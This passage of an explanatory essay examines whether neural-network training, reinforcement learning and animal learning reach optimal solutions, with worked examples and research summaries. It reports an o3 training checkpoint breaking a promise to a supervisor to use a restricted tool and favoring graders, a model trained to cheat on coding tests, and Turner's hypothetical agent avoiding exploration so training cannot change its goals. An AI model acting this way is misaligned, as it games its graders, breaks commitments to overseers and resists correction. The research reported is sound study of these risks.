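If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of penalty to advantage would make the switch take four times as long. The measured switching times did grow faster than the number of tasks, though the last two switches came later than predicted. Wider networks behaved as if they had a smaller complexity penalty, which agrees with the higher thresholds Raventós and colleagues found in larger models.

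This is unusually good evidence for the joint reading, because the researchers measured complexity with compression software and could check that measure against new runs. However, for three of the classification settings, they had to multiply the size of the general method's program by five to get a good match, because the software's measure didn't reflect how hard that method was for a transformer.

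Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the threshold. Raventós and colleagues had found that, with enough tasks, transformers keep getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such transformers also get closer to the memorizing estimator, and do so faster. They think a long enough run would probably end in memorizing at every list length they examined. But as the two methods' predictions become more alike, the loss advantage of memorizing approaches zero, and the run needed can become arbitrarily long.

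On either account, the comparative reading fails for training runs of ordinary length. The experiments do support the weakened version, that a lower loss makes a solution more likely than it would otherwise be. The transformers learned the memorizing estimator quickly when its advantage in loss was large, but took a very long time to learn it, or never did, when the advantage was tiny.

How far this carries over to language models is uncertain, because the regression problem has two clear candidate solutions, whereas a language model could combine many partial methods. A network can also move from a more complex solution to a simpler one. In "grokking," it first memorizes its training examples and later switches to a simpler, general method with the same loss. Carroll and colleagues note that their two-term formula doesn't account for such a switch, although the smaller terms it omits might.

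### Does SGD minimize a different loss?

A defender of the minimal-loss assumption could reply that SGD does minimize something, and that the researchers were looking at the wrong quantity. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin made this idea precise in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2021). Gradient descent takes straight steps of a fixed size, so it departs slightly from the smooth path that infinitely small steps would follow. They showed that it stays closer to the smooth path for a modified loss:

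modified loss = loss + (η/4) × (length of the gradient)²

On the parabola L(x) = ½x² with η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9. In the same time, the smooth path for the original loss multiplies x by 0.9048, and the path for the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003, which is closer to the gradient descent step. The modified loss adds a term that penalizes steep places, so training tends to follow a less steep path.

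In full-batch training, this term can't give a worse minimum a lower total loss than the global one. The gradient is zero at every minimum, so the term is zero there too, and every minimum keeps its original loss. The term can only affect which minimum training reaches.

SGD differs from full-batch gradient descent because its gradient varies from batch to batch. Samuel Smith, Dherin and colleagues showed in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) that, for a small learning rate η, the average path of SGD follows a modified loss whose extra term is η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. At a minimum of the full loss, the batch gradients average to zero, but the extra term is still positive unless every batch gradient is zero.

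Suppose minimum A has a loss of 0.10 and an average squared batch gradient of 4, while B has a loss of 0.11 and an average squared batch gradient of 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the modified losses are 0.110 for A and 0.1125 for B, so A is better. With η = 0.02, they are 0.120 and 0.115, so B is better, even though neither solution's original loss has changed. If a network fits every example perfectly, all the batch gradients are zero and the extra term disappears.

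The learning rate and the batches determine the modified loss before training starts, so it can be tested. Smith and colleagues added its extra term to the original loss, trained with a small learning rate, and found that this could improve accuracy on new data, as larger learning rates often do.

But even with the modified loss, we can't infer that training will produce A from the fact that A has a lower loss. We would also need to know how much the batch gradients vary at A and at B, and nobody can estimate that for two solutions described only in words. Using the modified loss is therefore a version of the joint reading, with the extra term as one part of the inductive bias. To explain the regression experiments, Carroll and colleagues used λ and Wurgaft and colleagues used the size of a compressed program, rather than this extra term.

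The modified loss also stops working at large learning rates. If the learning rate η times the curvature is above 1, a step jumps across the minimum, which no smooth downhill path can do. At the edge of stability, where many networks train, this product is about 2. Even at lower learning rates, the formula is only a first correction, and the next is generally not the gradient of any function. Pakman and colleagues cite a related argument by Arora and colleagues that explicit penalties alone can't capture the bias of gradient-based training.

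One could keep adding terms to the loss until the network that training produced had the lowest total. This is always possible, because one can add a term for the distance from that network, which is zero only for the network itself. If such terms are allowed, the assumption that training minimizes loss is true of every possible run, so it can't be used to predict what a run will produce.

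## Does reinforcement learning find the highest reward?

Free energy and the modified loss are both defined for a fixed set of training data. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions determine the data. An agent that never opens a door gets no evidence about what is behind it, and training can't reinforce an action the agent never takes.

In a fixed environment, the expected reward is still a fixed function of the policy's parameters, so in principle training could increase it step by step, as gradient descent reduces a loss. But training has to estimate the slope from the actions the current policy takes. Some methods also use stored experience to train part of the agent to predict reward, and choose actions using those predictions. When the agent's behavior changes, the stored experience changes too, which changes the loss on the predictions. In the exchange with Christiano, Turner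 gave this changing loss as one reason to doubt that such training heads for a global optimum.

### A better action that the agent rarely tries

Suppose an agent has two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0.5. Its policy keeps a score for each action, a and b, and picks A with probability

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

This is a softmax policy. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p, and its slope is 0.5p(1 − p) for a and the negative of that for b. Policy gradient training moves both scores uphill. If it uses the exact slope and very small steps, then

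rate of change of p = p²(1 − p)²

This landscape has no traps, since the rate is always positive and p rises towards 1 from any start between 0 and 1. But the rate is tiny when p is small. If time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, an agent starting at p = 0.001 takes about 1,013 units to reach even odds, while one starting at p = 0.1 takes about 13.

The table compares this with supervised learning, where A is labeled as the right answer and training minimizes cross-entropy. The last column covers GRPO, which compares several attempts at a task, in the ideal case where each group of attempts is very large.

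| Starting probability of A | Supervised learning | Exact policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 13 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 108 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 1,013 | 32 |
| 0.0001% | 7.4 | about 1 million | 1,000 |

Time units aren't strictly comparable between columns, but we can compare how the times grow. Making A ten times rarer adds about one unit to supervised learning's time but multiplies the policy gradient's time by about ten. This supports Turner's reply to Christiano that supervised learning is a different case.

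The strict reading is true of this agent only in the limit. Raising p from 50% to 99.9% takes another 1,013 units, and p never reaches 1. If the developers stop training after 500 units, an agent that started with p at 0.1% still picks the worse action about 99.8% of the time.

Sampling makes this worse because a real agent has to try A before training can use the result. GRPO takes each attempt's reward, subtracts its group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* explains that if every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the results of this calculation are all zero and the group contributes nothing to training. With groups of eight and p = 0.001, that happens in 99.2% of groups.

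The division also affects how sensitive training is to small differences in reward, which Christiano's argument about reward optimizers depends on. The same small difference has less effect on tasks where rewards vary more for other reasons. If one attempt out of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0.99, the best attempt scores 2.65, the same as if the others had earned 0. But if rewards within the group also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an extra 0.01 of reward raises an attempt's score by only 0.02.

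### The raspberry and the blueberry

An agent might also avoid the higher-reward action on purpose. Turner described an agent that has come to want raspberries because it earned a reward of 1 for each one it reached. It now faces a maze with a blueberry at the end that is worth a reward of 100. If the agent understands how its training works, it can predict that reaching the blueberry would reinforce whatever led it there, and that it would then start going after blueberries instead of raspberries. That would mean fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze and never has the experience that training would need to change it.

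Another commenter replied that this is a bizarre combination of abilities. An agent that can predict the effects of future training updates can surely predict that the blueberry brings more reward, and any sensible planner would get it. The commenter offered to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would take the blueberry.

The bet is probably a good one, but it doesn't settle Turner's case. EfficientZero's designers built it to rank plans by predicted reward, while Turner's agent ranks them by the raspberries they lead to. That agent can predict that the blueberry earns more reward and still not pursue it, as a person can know that a drug is pleasurable and avoid it for fear of addiction. A third participant made a similar point, that a planner may choose actions using learned values that differ from its reward predictions. The commenter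 answered that EfficientZero also uses learned values and doesn't fail in this way, and that a mismatch can be possible without being common.

The two-action example shows that an agent can miss the blueberry without planning anything. The larger reward speeds up exact policy gradient training by a factor of 198. An agent that initially enters the maze one time in a thousand therefore takes about 5 time units to reach even odds of entering, but one that initially enters one time in a million takes about 5,000. A low enough initial chance of trying an action can offset the speedup from any finite reward.

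Turner's story requires an agent that has goals other than reward, understands its own training and can keep its exploration close to zero. Turner presented this as a sufficient condition for training to miss the highest reward, and was unsure when agents would start to behave this way. Christiano doubted that exploration is the obstacle, because an imperfect reward already differs from task completion during ordinary attempts. That reply works for a model that flatters its raters slightly too much, because such answers are common, but it works less well for a strategy that is rewarded only after the agent has carried out every step.

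### When two strategies earn the same reward

The choice of training rule matters even if the agent finds the highest reward, because several strategies may earn it. Suppose two strategies each earn a reward of 1, and an agent at first uses one in 6% of its attempts and the other in 3%. The remaining 91% fail. The table shows the mix of the two strategies under four training rules once 99% of attempts succeed.

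| Training rule | Share of the more common strategy | Share of the less common strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy gradient | 95.6% | 3.4% |
| Multiply each probability by a factor that depends only on its reward | 66% | 33% |
| Penalty for departing from the starting policy | 66% | 33% |
| Bonus for randomness | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Policy gradient training turns a 2 to 1 ratio in how often the agent uses two strategies into 28 to 1, although neither strategy earns more reward. The agent uses one strategy more often at the start, so training reinforces it more often, which is the rich-get-richer dynamic that Geodesic describes. The collapse toward that strategy continues throughout training, but more and more slowly.

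Reinforcement learning can make a worse action more likely relative to a better one. If actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 start with probabilities of 0.1%, 9.9% and 90%, the policy gradient initially raises the score of the 0.9 action 88 times as fast as the score of the best action.

The penalty for departing from the starting policy is common in the training of language models. If its size is c times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the policy with the best total of reward minus penalty satisfies

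odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B)/c)

This is the formula used earlier to illustrate the joint reading, with the starting policy as the inductive bias and 1/c as β, and it gives the best penalized policy exactly. If c = 0.1, the advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of A by about 148. For the agent that starts by picking A one time in a thousand, the best penalized policy therefore picks A only 13% of the time. Even perfect optimization would leave this agent far from the highest reward, because the developers chose an objective that also penalizes departures from the starting policy.

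### How far language models get beyond their starting point

A language model begins reinforcement learning with many strategies it learned from text. One view is that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo Chamber* that it amplifies behaviors from pre-training. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* proposes a mechanism in which each pattern of reasoning keeps a fairly stable success rate during training, but the model changes how often it uses each pattern. If one pattern succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, a model that goes from using the better one in a fifth of its attempts to four fifths improves from 48% to 72% without getting better at either.

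The usual way to test this view is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training can greatly increase a model's reward while reducing the number of problems it solves given many attempts. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time before training, then always solve one and never the other afterward. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 50%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only one of the two.

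*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the starting model's behavior to forecast what reinforcement learning will do. It borrows the replicator equation from population genetics, which gives

rate of change of reward = κη × σ_R

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward within a group of attempts, and κη is a constant that the developers fitted to a single run. Across 318 runs, the forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains from training. Reward rose while attempts still differed in quality and levelled off at the starting model's pass@k ceiling. The same approach predicted whether a reward function would amplify or suppress particular kinds of misbehavior.

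Being rare slows a strategy's growth less under the replicator equation than under the exact policy gradient. For an all-or-nothing reward and very large groups, σ_R is √(R(1 − R)), where R is the success rate. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% then takes 1.6 times as long as raising it from 10% to 50%, compared with 76 times as long under the policy gradient. If language models follow the replicator equation, the main danger for rare strategies is that every attempt in a group fails, which makes σ_R zero.

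After unusually long reinforcement learning on unfamiliar reasoning tasks, however, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved some problems on every attempt, although its starting model had failed them every time researchers sampled it. This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable at what it already does measurably often. It doesn't prove that the starting probability was zero, since no successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

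Amplification can also produce new abilities by combining old ones. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the starting model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the hard one 73% of the time. The starting model could already do each step occasionally, but in practice sampling from it would not have revealed the full solution. The result therefore depends on the range of training tasks as well as the length of the run.

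*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the gains in reasoning come from a rank-1 part of the change in the weights, meaning a matrix that equals one column multiplied by one row. This fits the view that training redirects existing abilities, though a simple change to the weights could have complicated effects.

Training can also settle on a strategy that earns clearly less than the best one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Questions could include a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model ended up answering almost independently of hints. When trained with hints that were right at least half the time, it ended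 up following almost every hint, even wrong ones.

A model that follows every hint earns reward only when the hint is right. In the 50% condition, it earns half the reward it could get by doing the sums correctly. The model was small and trained for only 100 updates, so arithmetic may have been too hard for it to learn in that time. But reinforcement learning should produce this pattern when a model starts out using an easy strategy often and the best one rarely.

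### When training favors reasoning about reward

The hint-following model didn't have to know anything about its reward. *Physics of RL* asks when training will instead favor models that think about reward and act to get it. Its toy model sorts every attempt into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that rely on "local skill," meaning methods that fit the particular task. In each training environment it tracks

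- how often the model uses reward-seeking reasoning;
- how much reward the model earns with that reasoning and how much it earns without it (the difference is the skill gap);
- how fast each of the two skills improves with practice, which the essay calls learnability;
- how much the lessons from one environment carry over to others.

As Puria (2026) restates the argument in *Puria's Shortform*, a highly rewarded behavior becomes more skillful and strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations. The essay assumes that either skill can earn the full reward with enough practice, so the two approaches have the same maximum reward. The result therefore depends on which gets ahead before the other catches up.

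With only one environment, reward-seeking can outcompete local methods if it starts with more skill and they are slow to catch up, or if it starts level and improves much faster. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if what it learns transfers between them better than what local methods learn. For example, thinking about what a grader checks might be useful in both a coding task and a legal one, whereas a trick for sorting lists is useful only in the coding task.

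A simplified version of the model shows why diversity can make up for a rare start. Let p be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning in each of N environments, and suppose that

rate of change of the log odds of p = N × p(1 − p) × skill gap

The factor N appears because every environment reinforces the same habit. Local skills don't transfer, so the skill gap closes equally fast however many environments there are. If the gap starts at 0.5 and adds up to 1 over the whole run as it shrinks, N has to exceed 13 for reward-seeking to reach even odds before the gap closes when p starts at 10%. That threshold rises to 108 when p starts at 1% and to 1,013 when it starts at 0.1%. These are the same numbers as in the two-action example, and the reason is the same. Training can't often reinforce a habit that rarely occurs, but a thousand environments provide a thousand times as many opportunities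 to do so.

The assumption that one skill transfers fully and the other not at all is extreme. The essay also includes simulations in which environments differ in difficulty and share lessons only to the extent that they are similar. Reward-seeking still increased with the diversity of environments, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

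The essay warns against taking the details of its model seriously. Real attempts don't fall neatly into two classes, and a system that gets better at a task would presumably also get better at it while thinking about reward. Including this improvement would make training more likely to favor reward-seeking. On the other side, a commenter wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to acquire. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skill in each environment, training may do better to develop that skill further than to develop reward-seeking as well.

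The same commenter pointed out that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that helps in many environments, since arithmetic does too. So the diversity result only gives a reason to expect methods that work widely, and thinking about reward is one of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seekers aren't special even among systems that aim to do well in training. One system might seek reward over the whole training episode and another only the return on its current action, and both could do well.

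Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalizes such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in how common a trait is into separate training pressures that researchers can measure. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Fixing the computation matters because a model trained in more environments then gets less practice in each one, so skills specific to one environment have less time to catch up with general strategies.

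### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what it thinks will earn reward behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measuring how its behavior changes. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behavior depends on those beliefs.

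Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it, or may recognize a test and give the answer it thinks the testers hope for. The researchers therefore trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treat the claim as established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI system behaves, so the model can't just copy behavior from them.

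Changing a belief about the grader alone gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader rewards one style of code and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. So each set of documents also gives some other authority the opposite preference. In one copy of the model, the grader G prefers a feature f and the other authority D prefers its absence. In a second copy the preferences are the other way around. The measure is

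grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't

If 80% of the first copy's programs have the feature and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The researchers usually converted the rates to log odds before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

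The researchers first checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified which authority each copy had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that a similarly trained version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had picked up cheating less thoroughly.

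The main experiment used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The features were harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the model's responsiveness to the grader and to other authorities grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive specifically to graders, rather than to authorities it had read about in general. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

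In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
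|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. Before this extra training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did after training on documents that said finishing is rewarded. Its ordinary behavior looks like that of a model that assumes graders reward finished tasks. Højmark and colleagues also found that both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. This is a good reason to compare the two conditions with each other rather than with the original model.

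Reading the model's reasoning would have been an easier but less reliable test. The reasoning is sometimes blunt about satisfying a grader. For example, when a prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a stray note about a grader rewarding even ones, a late checkpoint answered 4 to satisfy the grader. But on evaluations designed to bring out such behavior, the two checkpoints mentioned graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

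These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to reward. They fit Christiano's view that training will tend to select policies that aim at reward once a model understands enough about its situation. They also fit the diversity hypothesis but don't test it, because they come from a single run that didn't vary the number of environments.

Even a model that strongly seeks reward may not earn the highest reward, because it can be wrong about what its grader rewards. The grader preferences described in the invented documents were false, so a model that acted on them to gain reward could lose reward instead.

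## Do animals and people learn the best available behavior?

Unlike a neural network, the brain has no loss that someone chose before training. So when an animal or a person settles on behavior that earns less reward than it could, learning may have stopped short of the best behavior, or it may have been improving something other than what the experimenter measured.

### Do brains have a loss?

Any behavior minimizes some loss. A pigeon that stands still, for example, perfectly minimizes movement. The claim that a brain has a loss is therefore informative only if researchers name the loss in advance and use it to predict changes they haven't yet observed.

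*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* hypothesizes that evolution equipped brains to optimize cost functions across many domains.

 

Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021), in *How learning unfolds in the brain*, treat learning as the product of an objective, a learning rule and constraints such as how neurons connect. They find this promising partly because networks trained on a task often develop activity like that of animals' neurons during the same task. But they also describe three features of brains that fit it poorly:

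- Neurons vary together in patterns that stay much the same over hours of learning, even when changing them would help.
- Several learning processes operate at once, even when a person just reaches for an object. Some respond to the error in the hand's direction and others only to success or failure.
- Much of the change in neural activity has nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, pauses in the task caused large shifts in monkeys' motor cortex, which altered the movement of the cursor they were controlling.

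If a brain has several objectives, the lowest loss depends on how much weight each one gets. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* that biological behavior generally can't be reduced to a single objective. A fast, careless forager and a slow, accurate one may both be doing as well as possible, in that neither can improve its speed or accuracy without losing some of the other.

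*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) tested a specific loss in a study of vision. The researchers trained three macaques to tell eight objects apart in 800 varied images. They then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognizing objects, and compared the recordings with those from three untrained monkeys. A simple classifier scored about 23% higher at distinguishing the objects when it used the trained monkeys' neural responses.

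Sörensen and colleagues also used gradient descent to train 660 artificial networks on the same images. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the trained monkeys. In 59 of the 208, the layer corresponding to the recorded area had changed about as much as the monkeys' neurons on all three of the study's measures. These 59 also came closest to predicting changes that the researchers hadn't used to select the networks, such as how much more information the neurons carried about an object's position and size.

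This part of the brain changed roughly as it would if something like gradient descent had been improving performance on the task. Several learning rules could produce similar changes, so this doesn't mean that the brain uses gradient descent. Nor does it mean that the brain reached a minimum. The study also compared different animals, rather than the same animals before and after training.

O'Reilly (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, that the cortex approximates backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in artificial networks. On this account, neurons first represent a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, the outcome. The difference between the two levels of activity approximates the gradient of the prediction error. To reduce the error, a synapse (a connection between neurons) therefore only has to strengthen when activity rises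 from the prediction to the outcome and weaken when it falls.

O'Reilly cites an experiment in which Jang and colleagues stimulated pairs of connected neurons for 200 milliseconds at a time. Synapses strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses per second halfway through, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and didn't change when it stayed at either rate. The older Hebbian theory, in which synapses strengthen when both neurons are very active, wrongly predicts strengthening at a steady 50. This is good evidence about single synapses under artificial stimulation, but the claim that such changes add up to gradient descent across the whole cortex depends much more on simulations. If O'Reilly is right, the loss is prediction error, so a brain could minimize it without choosing the most rewarding actions.

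Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, propose a way to tell learning rules apart. If researchers decide how a monkey's neurons move a cursor, they know the true gradient. A brain that relies on an outdated internal estimate of how its neurons affect the cursor should deviate from that gradient in a predictable direction, whereas trial-and-error learning should follow it on average. The method identified the right rule in simulated brains. In real brains, the target of optimization is generally unknown, according to the review *Distinctive properties of biological neural networks and recent advances in bottom-up approaches*. Most experimenters therefore use an outside measure, such as food earned or energy spent, and compare the animal's or person's score with the best possible one.

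### The matching law

In *Relative and absolute strength of response*, Herrnstein (1961) studied pigeons that could peck either of two keys for food. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein found what researchers now call the matching law:

share of choices given to A = share of rewards that came from A

If a pigeon gets 70% of its food from the left key, it makes about 70% of its pecks there. Equivalently, every option the animal uses gives the same average reward per choice, called the option's return. One explanation is melioration, in which an animal shifts toward whichever option currently has the higher return and stops shifting when the returns are equal.

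Equal returns from the options may not produce the most reward, because choosing an option can change what the options pay later. Suppose option A pays 0.6 − 0.5x and option B pays 0.5 − 0.5x, where x is the share of recent choices that went to A.

| Recent share of A (x) | A pays | B pays | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

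A always gives 0.1 more reward than B at the moment of choice, so a meliorating animal shifts toward A until it chooses nothing else. It then gets 0.1 per choice, though it could get 0.5 by always choosing B. The average reward follows a straight line, 0.5 − 0.4x, where x is the fraction of choices that go to A. The animal therefore does badly because its learning rule moves it toward lower average reward, not because it gets stuck at a local optimum.

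In *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, Loewenstein and Seung (2006) proved that a simple kind of synaptic learning generically leads to matching. In this kind of learning, synapses change in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity, which is positive when the two tend to be above average at the same time.

In the example, let a neuron's activity be 1 when the animal chooses A and 0 when it chooses B. At x = 0.5, the average product of reward and activity is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, and the product of their averages is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The covariance is the difference, 0.025, so the synapse favoring A strengthens. For any x, the covariance is 0.1x(1 − x), which is positive unless the animal already chooses only one option. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* shows that the choices of an animal with such synapses follow the replicator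 equation, the same equation used to forecast gains from reinforcement learning in language models.

The rule goes wrong because it compares each reward only with current activity. Suppose x is the share of A in the last 20 choices. Choosing A instead of B gains 0.1 now but raises x by 0.05 for the next 20 choices, which lowers each of their rewards by 0.025, or 0.5 in total. The net effect is −0.4, which is the slope of the average reward with respect to x. Loewenstein and Seung show that synapses would generically maximize reward if they responded to the sum of the covariances between reward and all past activity. To do this, synapses would need to keep some trace of activity for as long as it affects reward.

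Fruit flies also roughly match their choices to their rewards. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) let 18 flies choose repeatedly between two odors and rewarded them by activating their sugar-sensing neurons with light. The flies split their choices slightly too evenly for exact matching, a common pattern called undermatching. In *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, Loewenstein (2008) shows that synapses would produce undermatching if they followed the covariance rule imprecisely. This fits the fly data, but there are other explanations of undermatching.

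### When matching costs food

Whether matching is a mistake depends on the schedule of rewards. A small example in Prelec (1982) distinguishes matching from two kinds of maximizing. Its figures fit a setup in which an animal chooses between A and B, and each choice of A has a 3% chance of producing a reward. On every trial, a reward also has a 2% chance of appearing at B if none is there already, and it stays until the animal chooses B.

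| Rule | Pattern of choices | Rewards per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize total reward | A twelve times, then B once | 4.55 |
| Best random mix | B about 10% of the time | 4.40 |
| Pick whichever is likelier to pay now | Alternate A and B | 3.48 |
| Match, choosing at random | B about 66% of the time | 3.00 |

Matching requires B's return to equal A's, which is always 3%. So an animal that matches earns the same as it would if it never visited B.

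But if both options work like B, matching is the best random mix. When an animal chooses at random, visiting such an option slightly more often adds reward, per extra visit, equal to the square of the option's return. Matching makes the returns equal, so the gains from an extra visit are equal too. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* notes that a fixed sequence of choices would earn even more. Herrnstein's original experiment and the fly experiment both used schedules of this type, so they couldn't show that animals favor matching when it conflicts with earning more.

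Other experiments have created that conflict. Herrnstein and Gene Heyman gave animals one option that worked roughly like A and one like B. According to the abstract of their 1979 paper, as posted on Behaviorist Book Club, the animals lost about 60 rewards an hour by matching instead of maximizing.

Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, tested pigeons under two conditions. In the first, melioration (shifting toward the locally richer key) and maximization both predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right key, and they did. In the second, melioration predicted a shift to between 75% and 87.5%. The birds spent more time on the locally richer key, even though they had to avoid following it to get the most food. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Melioration revisited*, and most of their pigeons also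 followed the locally richer key.

These results count against both the strict and the comparative readings when the measure is food earned. The birds were capable of the better behavior, since in the first condition they had divided their time in a way that maximized food. But pigeons on a laboratory schedule may be applying a rule that works well when an option's future payoff depends less on their recent choices.

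### Walking and muscle coordination

Experiments on movement give evidence both for and against optimization. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (2015), Jessica Selinger and colleagues fitted people with robotic leg braces that resisted their knees more at some step rates than at others. This moved the lowest-energy step rate above or below the one people normally prefer. Walkers converged on the new lowest-energy rate within minutes, even though it saved them less than 5% of their energy. When the researchers pushed them away from it, they returned within seconds.

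This is strong evidence that people can find a minimum, because the walkers adjusted their step rate to match when the researchers moved it. But the search was easy, since step rate is a single number that people can vary smoothly. Some walkers also had to experience step rates that used less energy before they began to adapt, much as a reinforcement learning agent has to try an action before training can favor it.

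*Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization, Determine Motor Behavior* (Gowrishankar Ganesh and colleagues, 2010) describes a task in which people could succeed either by tensing opposing muscles, which takes a lot of effort, or by relaxing them. The researchers inconspicuously led people to use one solution or the other, then observed which they chose. People tended to repeat whichever successful solution they had used recently, even if it was the worse one and they had plenty of experience with the better one, so lack of exploration can't explain the result. Their behavior resembles gradient descent on the two-valley curve.

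Aymar de Rugy, Gerald Loeb and Timothy Carroll (2012) reached a more negative conclusion in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*. They recorded electrical activity from people's wrist muscles and used a computer model to convert it into a simulated force in real time, which let them change the simulated effect of each muscle. When they simulated paralyzing one muscle, people activated all their muscles more strongly, including those that didn't help, instead of relying on the useful ones. When they made one muscle's simulated force very noisy, people kept using it. Actual damage to a muscle didn't change the habitual pattern either.

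People can adjust their step rate without changing how they coordinate their muscles, but de Rugy and colleagues' task required new coordination. The two results are compatible if people optimize a few adjustable features of a movement and rely on good-enough habits for the rest. The experiments were also short compared with the years people took to form those habits, so they don't show that coordination would never adapt.

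### Learning with the brain activity one already has

Brain–computer interfaces let researchers look for the same limits in neural activity. Hennig and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys move a cursor to one of eight targets using the activity of about 90 neurons in the motor cortex. The researchers choose the formula that turns this activity into cursor movement, so they can calculate which activity would work best. When they change the formula, the monkey has to learn to produce different activity.

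*Neural Constraints on Learning* (Sadtler et al., 2014) tested how well monkeys learned new formulas for converting their neural activity into cursor movements. Within a day, the monkeys improved much more on formulas that relied on their neurons' usual patterns of shared activity than on formulas that required unusual ones. *Learning by Neural Reassociation* (Golub et al., 2018) examined how they improved. The monkeys kept roughly the same repertoire of activity patterns but used the patterns for different movements. This restored some of their performance, but less than new patterns would have allowed.

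For example, suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, and the cursor's speed is the sum of their rates above a resting level. If the researchers reverse the direction, the monkey can use its old high-activity pattern for the opposite movement. But if they make the speed equal to the difference between the rates, every pattern in the monkey's repertoire gives a speed of zero.

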